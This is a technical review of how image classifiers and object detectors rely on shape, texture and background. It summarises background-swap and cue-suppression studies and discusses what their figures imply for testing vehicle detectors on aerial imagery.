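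By this measure, ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape (0.56) and texture (0.57). The BagNet that works from 9-pixel squares scores 0.05 for shape and 0.72 for texture, as expected from its design. The measure also shows that the ratio can mislead. One version of adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels, raised ResNet-50's cue-conflict shape bias from 22 to 74 per cent, even though its sensitivity to shape fell from 0.56 to 0.43.

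The new benchmark is limited, though, because Kim and colleagues chose classes that can be identified well from one cue. When they added less distinctive classes, the benchmark no longer showed the expected effects of shape-focused training. Two similar armoured vehicles might well be less distinctive too.

### Preference and reliance

A model's preference is the cue it follows when two cues conflict, while its reliance on a cue is how much accuracy it loses when that cue is removed. For example, a detector might be able to recognise a tank by either its hull or its paint. If the tank has a paint scheme that appeared only on trucks in training, the detector may report a truck, which shows a preference for texture. If dust covers the paint, the detector may still report a tank because the hull is visible, which shows little reliance on texture.

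Both results can hold for the same detector. A detector with a low shape bias may still work when the paint is missing, and one that relies little on texture may still make errors when the paint scheme is misleading. Burgert and colleagues argue that earlier researchers used a test of preference to draw conclusions about reliance.

### Suppressing shape, texture and colour

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories and altered them in four ways:

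- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. Each square is about 75 pixels wide, so many parts of an object stay whole while its outline breaks up.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid. Squares about 37 pixels wide cut through many of the parts as well.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Neighbours of a similar colour get more weight, so the filter smooths fur or foliage but mostly preserves strong edges.
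- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the images, each shown for 200 milliseconds. This time the answer buttons showed words in alphabetical order, with an extra button for "not clear". Relative accuracy is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the intact ones, so 1 means no loss.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
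|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP (transformer trained with captions) | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy without fine texture but only slightly more than a quarter after the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so training explains the difference between them. Modern training does not always help this much. MobileNetV3, a network small enough for phones, scored 0.217 for local shape. A detector that must run on a small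 aircraft's onboard computer may have similar limits.

Some of the gain from modern training may arise because the models have already seen similar alterations. The modern recipe includes pasting rectangles from one photograph into another, which produces seams like those in a shuffled image. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge this kind of overlap between training and testing.

The 800 photographs were also easy, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of which look alike, average relative accuracy was 0.62 after texture suppression and 0.24 after local-shape suppression. Suppressing local shape still did more harm, but the loss from suppressing texture was much larger than on the 800 photographs. A system that must tell one model of tank from another may therefore lose more accuracy without texture than the models in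 the table did.

### Unequal doses

The experiment removed about half of the texture but more than four fifths of the shape, which weakens the comparison between columns. Burgert and colleagues scored how much of each cue survived, with the intact image at 1. The bilateral filter left a texture score of 0.52, and the 6 by 6 shuffle left a shape score of 0.18. The larger loss of accuracy from removing shape may partly reflect this difference.

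Shuffling also adds artificial grid lines to the image. As a control, the researchers drew the lines from a shuffled image over the intact one. With an 8 by 8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 0.540, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.069, so the lines account for much of the drop but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2's relative accuracy was 0.911 with the lines alone and 0.347 with full shuffling.

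Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the doses. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and find the combinations that best separate the 16 categories in intact images. They then compute

J = (spread between the category averages) / (spread within the categories)

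for the intact images and again for the altered ones. The index of damage is 1 − J_altered / J_intact. For example, if J falls from 4 to 1, the damage is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues disrupted texture with Gaussian blur and shape by warping the image smoothly instead of shuffling it. When the damage was equal, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, which reverses the earlier ranking.

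But as well as matching the doses, Jiang and colleagues used a warp instead of the shuffle, and that change may explain much of the reversal. Without matching, at one representative setting of each alteration, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. ResNet-50 kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72.3 per cent after warping. Blur also weakens edges, so it removes some shape as well as texture. The index measures damage to hand-designed features, which may not be the features a network needs. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the alterations, models, images and measurements they used.

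I would not treat either ranking as settled.

The dispute is partly about definitions, since a row of road wheels has both local shape (the contour of each wheel) and texture (the repeating pattern). A tester who used such filters in an acceptance test would face the same problem of comparing filter strengths that aren't equivalent.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both accept that preferring a cue is different from relying on it, and that training can change which cues a network uses. In both sets of experiments, removing colour reduced ResNet-50's accuracy less than removing the other cues did, and most transformers kept more accuracy than most convolutional networks. Neither side's results show that an ordinary convolutional network depends mainly on an object's complete outline.

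### Parts without the whole

In the finding "local shape, not texture", "local shape" means the shape of an object's parts, not its overall outline. The standard ResNet-50 kept 0.832 of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle, which could move a tank's turret to the bottom left corner and its wheels to the top right. Its accuracy collapsed only when the cuts went through the parts. A network like this can recognise wheels and a barrel in almost any arrangement, and it depends little on whether they are arranged as a tank.

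But people kept 0.965 after the same shuffle, even though they can use outlines. High accuracy on shuffled images therefore shows only that the observer doesn't need the outline when the parts are visible. To test whether a network can use the arrangement of parts at all, researchers need images of objects that can't be identified from their parts alone.

Doshi and colleagues made such images as "visual anagrams". For example, sixteen square patches form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image generator produces them by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Each step applies two corrections, one to make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and one to make the second look more like an elephant. The 72 pairs use nine kinds of animal. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly, which guessing would achieve about once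 in 81 attempts.

| Network | Pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|
| BagNets, three versions | 1.4 to 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with class labels | 23.6 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 61.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained with captions | 77.8 |

The BagNets, which process only small regions, scored near chance, so it is unlikely that a network could succeed by using the seams between patches. ResNet-50 solved just 12 of the 72 pairs. The labelled ViT and SigLIP have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.4 and 75.0 per cent), so accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal the difference between them. Their architectures are also similar, which suggests that training is the main cause of the difference.

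An experiment by Doshi and colleagues shows that DINOv2 uses the arrangement by attending to distant patches. Its score dropped sharply when they restricted attention in its middle layers to patches at most one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed attention only to more distant patches. The ViT trained with labels depended less on distant patches, although its design gives it the same access to them.

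Training on stylised images greatly raised shape bias but barely changed the anagram score. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, found a similar gap with an odd-one-out test. Each trial contains a photograph and two scrambled versions that keep its local patterns, and the network must pick out the photograph. People did so in 85.5 per cent of trials, the ordinary ResNet-50 in 69.4 per cent and a ResNet-50 trained only on stylised images in 52.6 per cent. A transformer trained to fill in hidden patches reached 93.7 per cent. This test is less strict than the anagrams, because a network might pick out the photograph by noticing that the other two look artificial.

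Wen and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 to tell intact images from scrambled ones. Its odd-one-out score rose to 98.6 per cent, but its accuracy on stylised images stayed near 25 per cent, so a network can evidently learn to use the arrangement of parts without learning to ignore texture.

The anagrams are painted animals on plain grey backgrounds, so the percentages will not carry over to vehicles in video. The ranking of networks may carry over better. Across the 86 networks, a measure of how much a network relies on the object instead of the background had a correlation of 0.76 with the anagram score, but only 0.32 with shape bias.

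### Images from above

Most of this evidence comes from photographs taken at ground level. Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five sets of high-resolution colour images from above, five medical sets and five sets of everyday photographs. Because the sets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled relative accuracy so that guessing scores 0:

relative accuracy = (A_altered − A_chance) / (A_intact − A_chance)

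The models for everyday photographs lost the most accuracy from shuffling and little from the texture filter. The models for overhead images lost less from shuffling, but the texture filter substantially reduced their accuracy on all five datasets, and converting the images to greyscale reduced it noticeably too. Many medical models depended most on colour.

Pretraining on ImageNet weakened the pattern but did not remove it. The pretrained overhead models lost up to 20 per cent less from texture or colour suppression and up to 7 per cent more from shape suppression. The choice of starting network therefore affects how much an overhead detector relies on texture.

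These results suggest testers should not assume that a detector for overhead sensors relies on texture as little as a model for everyday photographs does. They are weaker evidence about vehicles, because most of the tasks were to name a type of land cover or scene, such as farmland, beach or residential area. A field still looks like a field after the image is cut into squares and shuffled, so we would expect low reliance on shape in these tasks. The images were also in ordinary colour, so the results do not cover infrared or radar.

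Land-cover labels often refer to the ground surface itself. For a vehicle detector, that surface is background, but a network that has learned to recognise ground by its texture could use it to predict which vehicles are likely to be there.

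## Swapping the background behind an object

A background swap tests whether a classifier uses the ground behind a vehicle. Researchers keep the vehicle's pixels, replace the rest of the picture and check whether the classifier's answer changes. The main weakness is that the pasted vehicle may have rough edges and the wrong lighting, so a network could fail on the new picture even if it ignored the background. The better studies therefore include a control that separates the effect of pasting from the effect of the new background.

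All the experiments in this section use classifiers. The next section deals with detectors.

### ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, merged 370 of ImageNet's classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. The new set, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. They used a standard program to trace the outline of each object so they could cut it out and paste it onto another scene. The table shows four of the versions they made, with the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet.

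| Version | Object | Background | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.2 |
| Same-class | Cut out and pasted | From an image of the same class | 82.3 |
| Random-class | Cut out and pasted | From an image of a random class | 76.3 |
| Background only | Covered with strips of the surrounding scene | Unchanged | 17.8 |

Random backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 20 points compared with the originals. But accuracy had already dropped by 14 points on the same-class images, which have the same cut edges and a background that still suits the object. Xiao and colleagues therefore measure reliance by the background gap:

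background gap = same-class accuracy − random-class accuracy = 82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 points

This control may remove slightly too much. A dog photographed on a sofa might get a lawn from another dog picture, so some of the 14 points could come from losing the sofa.

The gap was between 6 and 14 points for five networks trained on ImageNet. It was between 13 and 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes, even though these used every suitable ImageNet picture, about four times as many as ImageNet-9 contains. For ResNet-50, the gap was 6.0 points after ImageNet training and 14.3 after nine-class training. Training on 144 narrower classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and adding more pictures of the same classes hardly changed it. The cause of the difference is still unknown, but a military classifier with a handful of vehicle classes has more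 in common with the nine-class networks.

Backgrounds alone contain a lot of information about the label. Networks trained on pictures without the objects classified about 40 to 50 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Some of this information comes from the size of the rectangle covering the object, which is a clue to the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never seen real backgrounds, still scored about 23 per cent on the background-only images.

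### Worst cases and necessary backgrounds

The background gap is an average over randomly chosen scenes. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most harmful scene for each object. For 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. A random scene would do this far less often. The most misleading insect background caused a network to label 52 per cent of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds had a much smaller effect.

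The researchers also estimate that a network trained on ImageNet-9 needed the background for about 35 per cent of the images, meaning it classified the original correctly but failed on the random-class version. This estimate doesn't use the same-class control. The network scored 86.0 per cent on the originals, 73.8 on same-class images and 53.6 on random-class images, so more than a third of the drop in accuracy appeared even when the background suited the object. The network probably needs the background for well under 35 per cent of the images.

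Training on random-class images raised accuracy on such images from 53.6 to 71.5 per cent and cut the background gap from 20.2 points to about zero. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0 to 73.2 per cent. Most of this loss seems to come from training on pasted pictures rather than from giving up a useful cue, because a network trained on same-class images, where the background was still informative, reached only 75.0 per cent on ordinary photographs. Varying the backgrounds more naturally, for example by photographing each vehicle in many places, might reduce accuracy much less.

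*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 networks and found that the more accurate ones used backgrounds more, yet lost less accuracy when the researchers kept the object and replaced its background. When the researchers painted the object white instead, ResNet-18 still picked the correct one of 1,000 classes for 0.9 per cent of the images. The most accurate network in the comparison, which was trained on a far larger collection of photographs, did so for 5.9 per cent.

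The choice of replacement background also matters. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of Pascal VOC photographs, accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 75 with a white background and to 46 with a textured one. Both replacements remove useful information, but a textured background can also add patterns associated with the wrong class. The study had no equivalent of the same-class control, so some of each loss may come from the cutting and pasting.

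### From related to unrelated scenes

*How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) introduces ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark that grades how badly a replacement background fits the object, which ImageNet-9 does not measure. It contains 1,137 scenes with the original object removed, and 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes.

The grade is the distance between the class of the pasted object and the class of the object that was originally in the scene. The researchers take this distance from trained classifiers. In a classifier's last layer, each class i has a list of weights, u_i, which the network combines with the features of the image to compute that class's score. Classes with similar weights tend to get high scores for similar pictures. The distance between classes i and j is

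D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

If the two lists are proportional, the distance is 0. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale, averaged them, and ranked all classes by their distance from each scene's original class. For a scene that originally contained a hen, other birds come early in the ranking.

Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects from the whole ranking into 260 of the scenes and ran 35 classifiers on the resulting 953,862 pictures. Average accuracy fell steadily with distance. Every model, including convolutional networks, transformers and a CLIP model, was less accurate on the farthest 25 classes than on the nearest 25. The drop ranged from 9 to 19 points, with a mean of 14.5.

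All of these pictures contain pasted objects, so pasting alone cannot explain why accuracy falls between near and far classes. The researchers tested whether objects from distant classes were smaller or harder to recognise. None of the 18 properties they checked, including size, position and outline complexity, had a correlation with distance above 0.027. They also fitted a regression that controlled for size, placement and the general difficulty of each scene and cut-out object. The mean decline shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points, mainly because some cut-out objects were harder than others, but it remained in all 35 models. In a separate sample of 30,000 pictures, controlling for visible seams around the object made almost no difference.

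The effect also varied widely between scenes. Accuracy fell with distance or stayed level in 184 of the 260 scenes, but rose in the other 76. The strongest declines were mostly in natural scenes, such as fields, forests, sand and snow. Weak or reversed effects were more common in human environments, such as roads, rooms and yards. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more uniform and so have closer links to particular classes, but they have not tested this explanation.

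### Which distance predicts the errors

The steady decline depends on how the researchers measure distance, but it appeared again when they took the distances from simple classifiers trained on the features of three other networks. Models from families that were not used to build the original scale also showed the decline, with a mean fall of 13.3 points.

Other measures gave different curves. With WordNet, a database that organises words by meaning, accuracy was higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle. A purely visual measure, the similarity between example photographs of two classes, gave the same U-shape. With distances between CLIP's representations of the class names, accuracy fell and then recovered, although CLIP's own accuracy declined on this scale. The measure that predicts errors therefore reflects how classifiers separate classes, and nobody has checked whether it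 matches human judgements of similarity. This is a concern for a terrain factor, because people choose and name its levels.

In the same study, six representative models identified the missing object from the background alone in 13.3 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes nearest to the correct one, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance. Showing the objects on plain backgrounds reduced accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points compared with the original photographs, so most of the information came from the object.

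The 13.3 per cent may partly reflect traces of the objects themselves. Bersch and colleagues filled the holes left by the removed objects using a neural network that generates plausible scenery. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such programs because one might fill a hole in a picture of a flower with an insect, restoring the object that the test had removed. Bersch and colleagues inspected each filled scene by eye and redid or rejected the bad ones, which should catch visible remnants but perhaps not every subtle one.

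### Found but lost

Some of these errors occur even though parts of the network have identified the object. A typical vision transformer computes its answer from the class token, an extra list of numbers that collects information from all the patches of the image. Bersch and colleagues applied the final classification step of ViT-B/16, which divides an image into 196 patches, to each patch separately to see which class that patch indicated.

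The network classified 57.2 per cent of a sample of 75,000 pictures correctly. It misclassified another 14.1 per cent even though at least 20 patches indicated the correct class. The researchers call these cases found-but-lost. In the remaining 28.7 per cent, few or no patches indicated the correct class, and these failures cause most of the drop in accuracy at large distances.

In 98.7 per cent of the found-but-lost errors, the correct class was among the network's top five answers, and it typically came second. Both the patches and the class token moved towards the correct class until the last layer, where the patches continued in that direction but the token moved away.

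The researchers then tested whether the information in the patches could correct the answer. Their rule swaps the first and second answers if three conditions hold:

- The two scores are close.
- The patches that indicate the second class form a tighter cluster than those that indicate the first.
- The two classes are not closely related.

The rule corrected 4,277 found-but-lost errors and 428 other errors, but turned 456 correct answers into wrong ones. The net gain was 4,249 pictures, or 5.7 percentage points. This figure is biased upward because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same pictures. With the same thresholds, four other transformers gained only 0.9 to 1.9 points.

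Bersch and colleagues present the rule as a diagnostic test, not a fix. They have not established why the token moves away from the correct class, or whether anything similar happens in convolutional networks. Detectors may lose objects this way less often, because they predict labels for many regions instead of one label for the whole picture.

### Small and off-centre objects

Objects in ImageNet tend to be large and central, and their bounding boxes fill about half of the picture on average. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested what happens when objects are smaller or off-centre. To build Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, they cut out the rectangle around each object, shrank it to one of three sizes and pasted it into the centre or top right corner of a scene. The scene was either the object's own background, with the hole filled in, or a random background.

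The table gives the results for ConvNeXt-Base, the most accurate of the five models in their main comparison. The differences come from unrounded scores.

| Pasted rectangle's share of the picture | Own background, centre (%) | Random background, centre (%) | Difference, centre | Difference, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| 9/64 | 74.4 | 50.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| 1/16 | 59.6 | 20.2 | 39.5 | 35.2 |

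The effect of the background roughly tripled as the object shrank. A small object provides less detail and leaves more of the background visible, so the background can influence the prediction more.

Position mattered less, because the difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds did not consistently grow when the object moved from the centre to the corner, although ConvNeXt was less accurate in the corner with either background. The same was true in a harsher version of the test, which placed nine dog breeds and a box turtle in scenes that the network could label without any object, such as volleyball courts. For the largest rectangles, the difference grew from 37.8 points in the centre to 62.8 in the corner, but for the smallest it shrank from 49.2 to 37.6.

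The experiment had no same-class control, so these differences are not background gaps in the ImageNet-9 sense. An object matches its original background in lighting and colour, and losing that match may exaggerate the effect of a random background. But each rectangle also includes a border of the original surroundings, which may help the network even in a random scene. When Fatima and colleagues cut along the object's outline instead, accuracy fell further, which they attribute to poor outlines around small and thin objects.

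A distant vehicle can fill much less than a sixteenth of an aerial image, so results from ordinary photographs could understate a detector's reliance on background. Training can greatly reduce this reliance. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of object size, position and background. For the smallest central objects, accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 11.8 to 54.6 per cent, and the difference in accuracy between backgrounds fell from 34.0 to 7.7 percentage points.

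Standard image alterations during training did not have the same effect. They raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 80.3 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the largest objects placed in corners against random backgrounds from 46.6 to 36.4 per cent.

### Networks trained on captions

CLIP-type networks learn from very large collections of captioned images, so they might see each object in more varied surroundings. Some of them cope well with background swaps. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large CLIP transformer classified 91.9 per cent of the random-class ImageNet-9 images correctly, and a CLIP ResNet-50 81.1 per cent. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.3 per cent in the test by Xiao and colleagues. Rubinstein and colleagues don't give same-class scores, so the background gap can't be calculated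 from their results.

In other tests, CLIP clearly relied on background. The Waterbirds dataset places cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds fell from 88.3 per cent on water to 70.1 on land, and its accuracy on landbirds fell from 99.1 per cent on land to 90.5 on water. On Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, a transformer trained on captions and then on ImageNet scored 44.8 per cent on the smallest central objects with their own backgrounds and 7.2 per cent with random ones.

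Photographs of real objects in unusual places avoid the problems of pasting. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang et al. (2024) tested models on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals against common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and less common ones, such as dirt. They found that many CLIP models do worse on the less common backgrounds, that larger models and better training data help, and that the effect on ImageNet models is limited.

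That last finding is doubtful. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) tested SigLIP2, a newer CLIP-type model, and a small ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. SigLIP2's accuracy fell from 92.0 per cent on the common backgrounds to 82.4 on the unusual ones, while ConvNeXt's fell further, from 87.3 to 71.6. The dataset's makers also used CLIP's accuracy to divide the pictures, according to *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025), which would tend to exaggerate CLIP's losses relative to other models.

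A further problem with real photographs is that the animal changes along with the background. Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds from CounterAnimal to see how much of the difference between its two groups was due to background. For a large CLIP model, the difference fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. More than half of it remained, probably because the animals in the unusual group are harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose or size.

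Agarwal and colleagues examined CLIP's errors one by one. They hid groups of similar image patches to measure how much each group contributed to CLIP's answer, then checked whether the important patches lay on the object or outside it. On CounterAnimal, they traced fewer than one in ten errors to the background, and the share was almost the same for photos with common backgrounds as for those with unusual ones. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

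They then used an image-editing program to place objects from 33 classes in 20 kinds of scene, from beaches to kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, with losses ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Even on these images, the method attributed only 15.6 per cent of the errors to the background, but the share rose to 33.9 per cent when the objects were smaller. An editing program may redraw the object as well as the scene, which could explain some of the loss. The method may also underestimate the background's influence, because attention passes information from background patches to object patches.

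### Cropping the background away

If the background misleads a network, removing it before classification can work well when the right region is known. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this with a large CLIP model on random-class ImageNet-9 images. Accuracy rose from 91.9 to 95.2 per cent when they used the true label to choose the region, but fell to 88.6 per cent when a program had to choose it without the label. In a real image, the region containing the vehicle is not known in advance.

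Cropping can also remove useful information. Janouskova and colleagues found that it lowered SigLIP2's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 82.1 to 77.2 per cent, although some of this loss came from badly placed crops. They also used the network to classify both the crop and the whole picture, weighted its confidence in each answer by how clearly a detector had found an object, and kept the answer with the higher score. This raised accuracy from 82.1 to 82.4 per cent on the ordinary photographs and from 82.4 to 84.3 per cent on CounterAnimal's unusual backgrounds.

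The benefit is much larger when the training pictures tie each class to one background. Janouskova and colleagues tested this with Spawrious, a synthetic set of dog pictures in which each breed has its own type of scene during training and the scenes change in the test. A small ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures classified 37.9 per cent of the test images correctly, while the same architecture trained and tested on crops reached 94.3 per cent. A ResNet-50 reached 80.9 per cent with whole pictures and 96.4 per cent with crops. Two networks trained on the same pictures can therefore differ greatly in how much they depend on the background.

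## How context makes detectors miss objects

A misleading background can make a detector miss an object entirely, where a classifier might give it the wrong label. If unfamiliar ground causes a detector to miss a tank, it outputs no box for the tank, and the operator has no sign that anything went wrong.

### Where the surroundings enter

Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, traced missed detections to the step at which the detector lost the object. In Faster R-CNN, the steps are roughly these:

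1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of features.
2. The detector lays many starting boxes over the grid, scores each for how likely it is to contain any object at all, and keeps about the best 1,000.
3. A second stage gives each remaining box a score for every class and for "background", and adjusts its edges.
4. The detector discards boxes whose class scores are all too low. Where several boxes for the same class overlap heavily, it keeps only the most confident one.

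The surroundings can affect the scores in steps 2 and 3, because the features inside a box also depend on pixels outside it. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) shows this with a picture in which the detector YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat as a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not correct the label, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that weren't part of the cat did. Putting random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog". This single example doesn't show how often pixels outside a box change its label.

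On ordinary COCO photographs, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8 per cent of objects at a confidence threshold of 0.3. Miller and colleagues found that in about 58 per cent of these misses, the detector had a well-placed box but scored its contents as background. In about 20 per cent, no box from step 2 fitted the object. In most of the rest, the detector either confused the object with another class or discarded a good box in favour of a badly placed one in step 4. In pictures taken by robots underground, 83 per cent of misses were objects scored as background.

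Newer detectors in the DETR family replace the starting boxes with a fixed set of queries, each a list of numbers. The detector uses attention to update each query with information from the whole image, then turns it into either a box or "no object". These detectors also have to separate objects from background.

### Five detectors on new backgrounds

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested how background affects this process in five detectors: Faster R-CNN, the fast single-stage YOLO26M, and three of the DETR family. They graded each new background by its compatibility with the object, measured by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

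NPMI(o, p) = log₂[ P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p)) ] / −log₂ P(o, p)

Here P(o) is the share of pictures that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show scene p, and P(o, p) is the share that do both. The NPMI is 0 if object and scene are independent, 1 if they always occur together and −1 if they never do. Suppose that among 1,000 pictures, 100 show desert, 50 contain a tank and 20 show a tank in a desert. If tanks and deserts were independent, we would expect 5 pictures with both, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 4 and the numerator is 2. The denominator is −log₂ 0.02, or 5.64, which gives an NPMI of 0.35. In the study's data, pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a zen garden.

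These values were estimated by running another detector, YOLO-World, over about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. If YOLO-World relies on context, it may report too many pizzas in pizzerias, which would inflate some values. Estimates made with the five tested detectors correlated with YOLO-World's at 0.68 to 0.78, but those detectors could also rely on context.

The main test used 1,079 COCO photographs, each with one labelled object from one of 30 classes, such as cars, boats, dogs and chairs. The researchers cut out each object and placed it on 30 backgrounds, ranging from incompatible to highly compatible. They softened the object's edges and adjusted its brightness towards that of the new scene to make the result less artificial. The table compares the results with those on the original photographs, at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

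| Detector | AP, as % of original | Missed detections (%) | False alarms (%) | All boxes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 81 | +90 | −61 | −44 |
| D-FINE | 87 | +152 | −33 | −31 |
| Faster R-CNN | 89 | +227 | −42 | −35 |
| RF-DETR | 78 | +184 | −53 | −43 |
| YOLO26M | 93 | +159 | −48 | −36 |

All five detectors missed more objects and output fewer boxes. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this prediction suppression, as opposed to confusion, in which wrong boxes replace the right ones. False alarms also fell, but this is weaker evidence of suppression than the rise in misses. The researchers had chosen backgrounds in which a detector found no objects, so the new scenes contained less that could be mistaken for an object than the originals.

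YOLO26M's AP barely fell, although its missed detections more than doubled. Suppose a detector finds 96 of 100 tanks on familiar ground and 88 of 100 on new ground. Its missed detections have tripled, but its recall has fallen by only 8 points, and its AP falls by a similar amount. If the detector also raises fewer false alarms on the new ground, its precision improves and AP falls even less. A tester who needs to know how many tanks the detector will miss should therefore ask for the number of misses at the threshold operators will use.

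### Boxes that never appear

A detector can miss an object because the object's box has fallen below the confidence threshold. An operator could fix this by lowering the threshold. To see how often this happened, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for candidates, which are output boxes with a confidence of at least 0.01 that overlapped the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. They divided the pairs of object and background into five equal groups by compatibility. The confidence column covers only objects that had a candidate on both the old and new backgrounds.

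| NPMI of object and background | Objects with a candidate (%) | Confidence of the best candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 to −0.19 | −22.5 | −3.3 |
| −0.19 to −0.11 | −7.3 | +0.3 |
| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6 | +0.8 |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9 | +0.7 |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9 | −0.6 |

On the least compatible backgrounds, the detector produced no candidate for more than a fifth of the objects that should have had one, while confidence in the remaining candidates barely fell. Lowering the confidence threshold recovered some of the missed objects, but a substantial gap remained even with the threshold near zero.

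The comparison probably understates the loss of confidence, because the second column leaves out objects whose candidates disappeared, and those may well have been the least confident detections. An object without a candidate may still have been proposed in step 2 and then classified as background in step 3, since a Faster R-CNN box with a class score of 0.005 doesn't count as a candidate. Miller and colleagues traced many ordinary misses to step 3, so some of the suppression may happen there. Which step causes the miss hardly matters to an operator, because lowering the threshold to any usable level won't recover the object.

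Detectors did best on backgrounds of middling compatibility and worse on the most compatible ones. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, that incompatible scenes provide too little support for the object, while highly compatible ones create specific expectations about its lighting, size and position that a pasted object doesn't meet. Another possibility is that selecting only backgrounds without detectable objects left unusual examples of the most compatible scenes, such as a street without cars. The peak in the middle may also be partly due to NPMI, the compatibility measure used here, since the previous section's classifiers showed either a steady decline or a U-shape depending on how researchers measured compatibility.

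### How large the effect is

A rise of 227 per cent is hard to interpret without the number of misses it started from. The closest figure in the study is for a retrained YOLO26M, which missed 0.123 objects per image on 990 unaltered photographs, or about 12 per 100 images. From that starting point, YOLO26M's rise of 159 per cent would bring it to about 32 misses per 100 images. The same percentage rise from 4 misses per 100 images would bring it to only about 10.

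The averaging method also makes the headline figures larger. Zlotnikov and colleagues averaged the changes along the NPMI scale rather than over images. The most compatible fifth of the pairs covers more than half the length of that scale, so it gets far more weight than the many pairs in the middle, where detectors did best. In a second version of the test, which used all 4,952 usable COCO validation images and measured one randomly chosen object in each, missed detections rose by 24 to 72 per cent.

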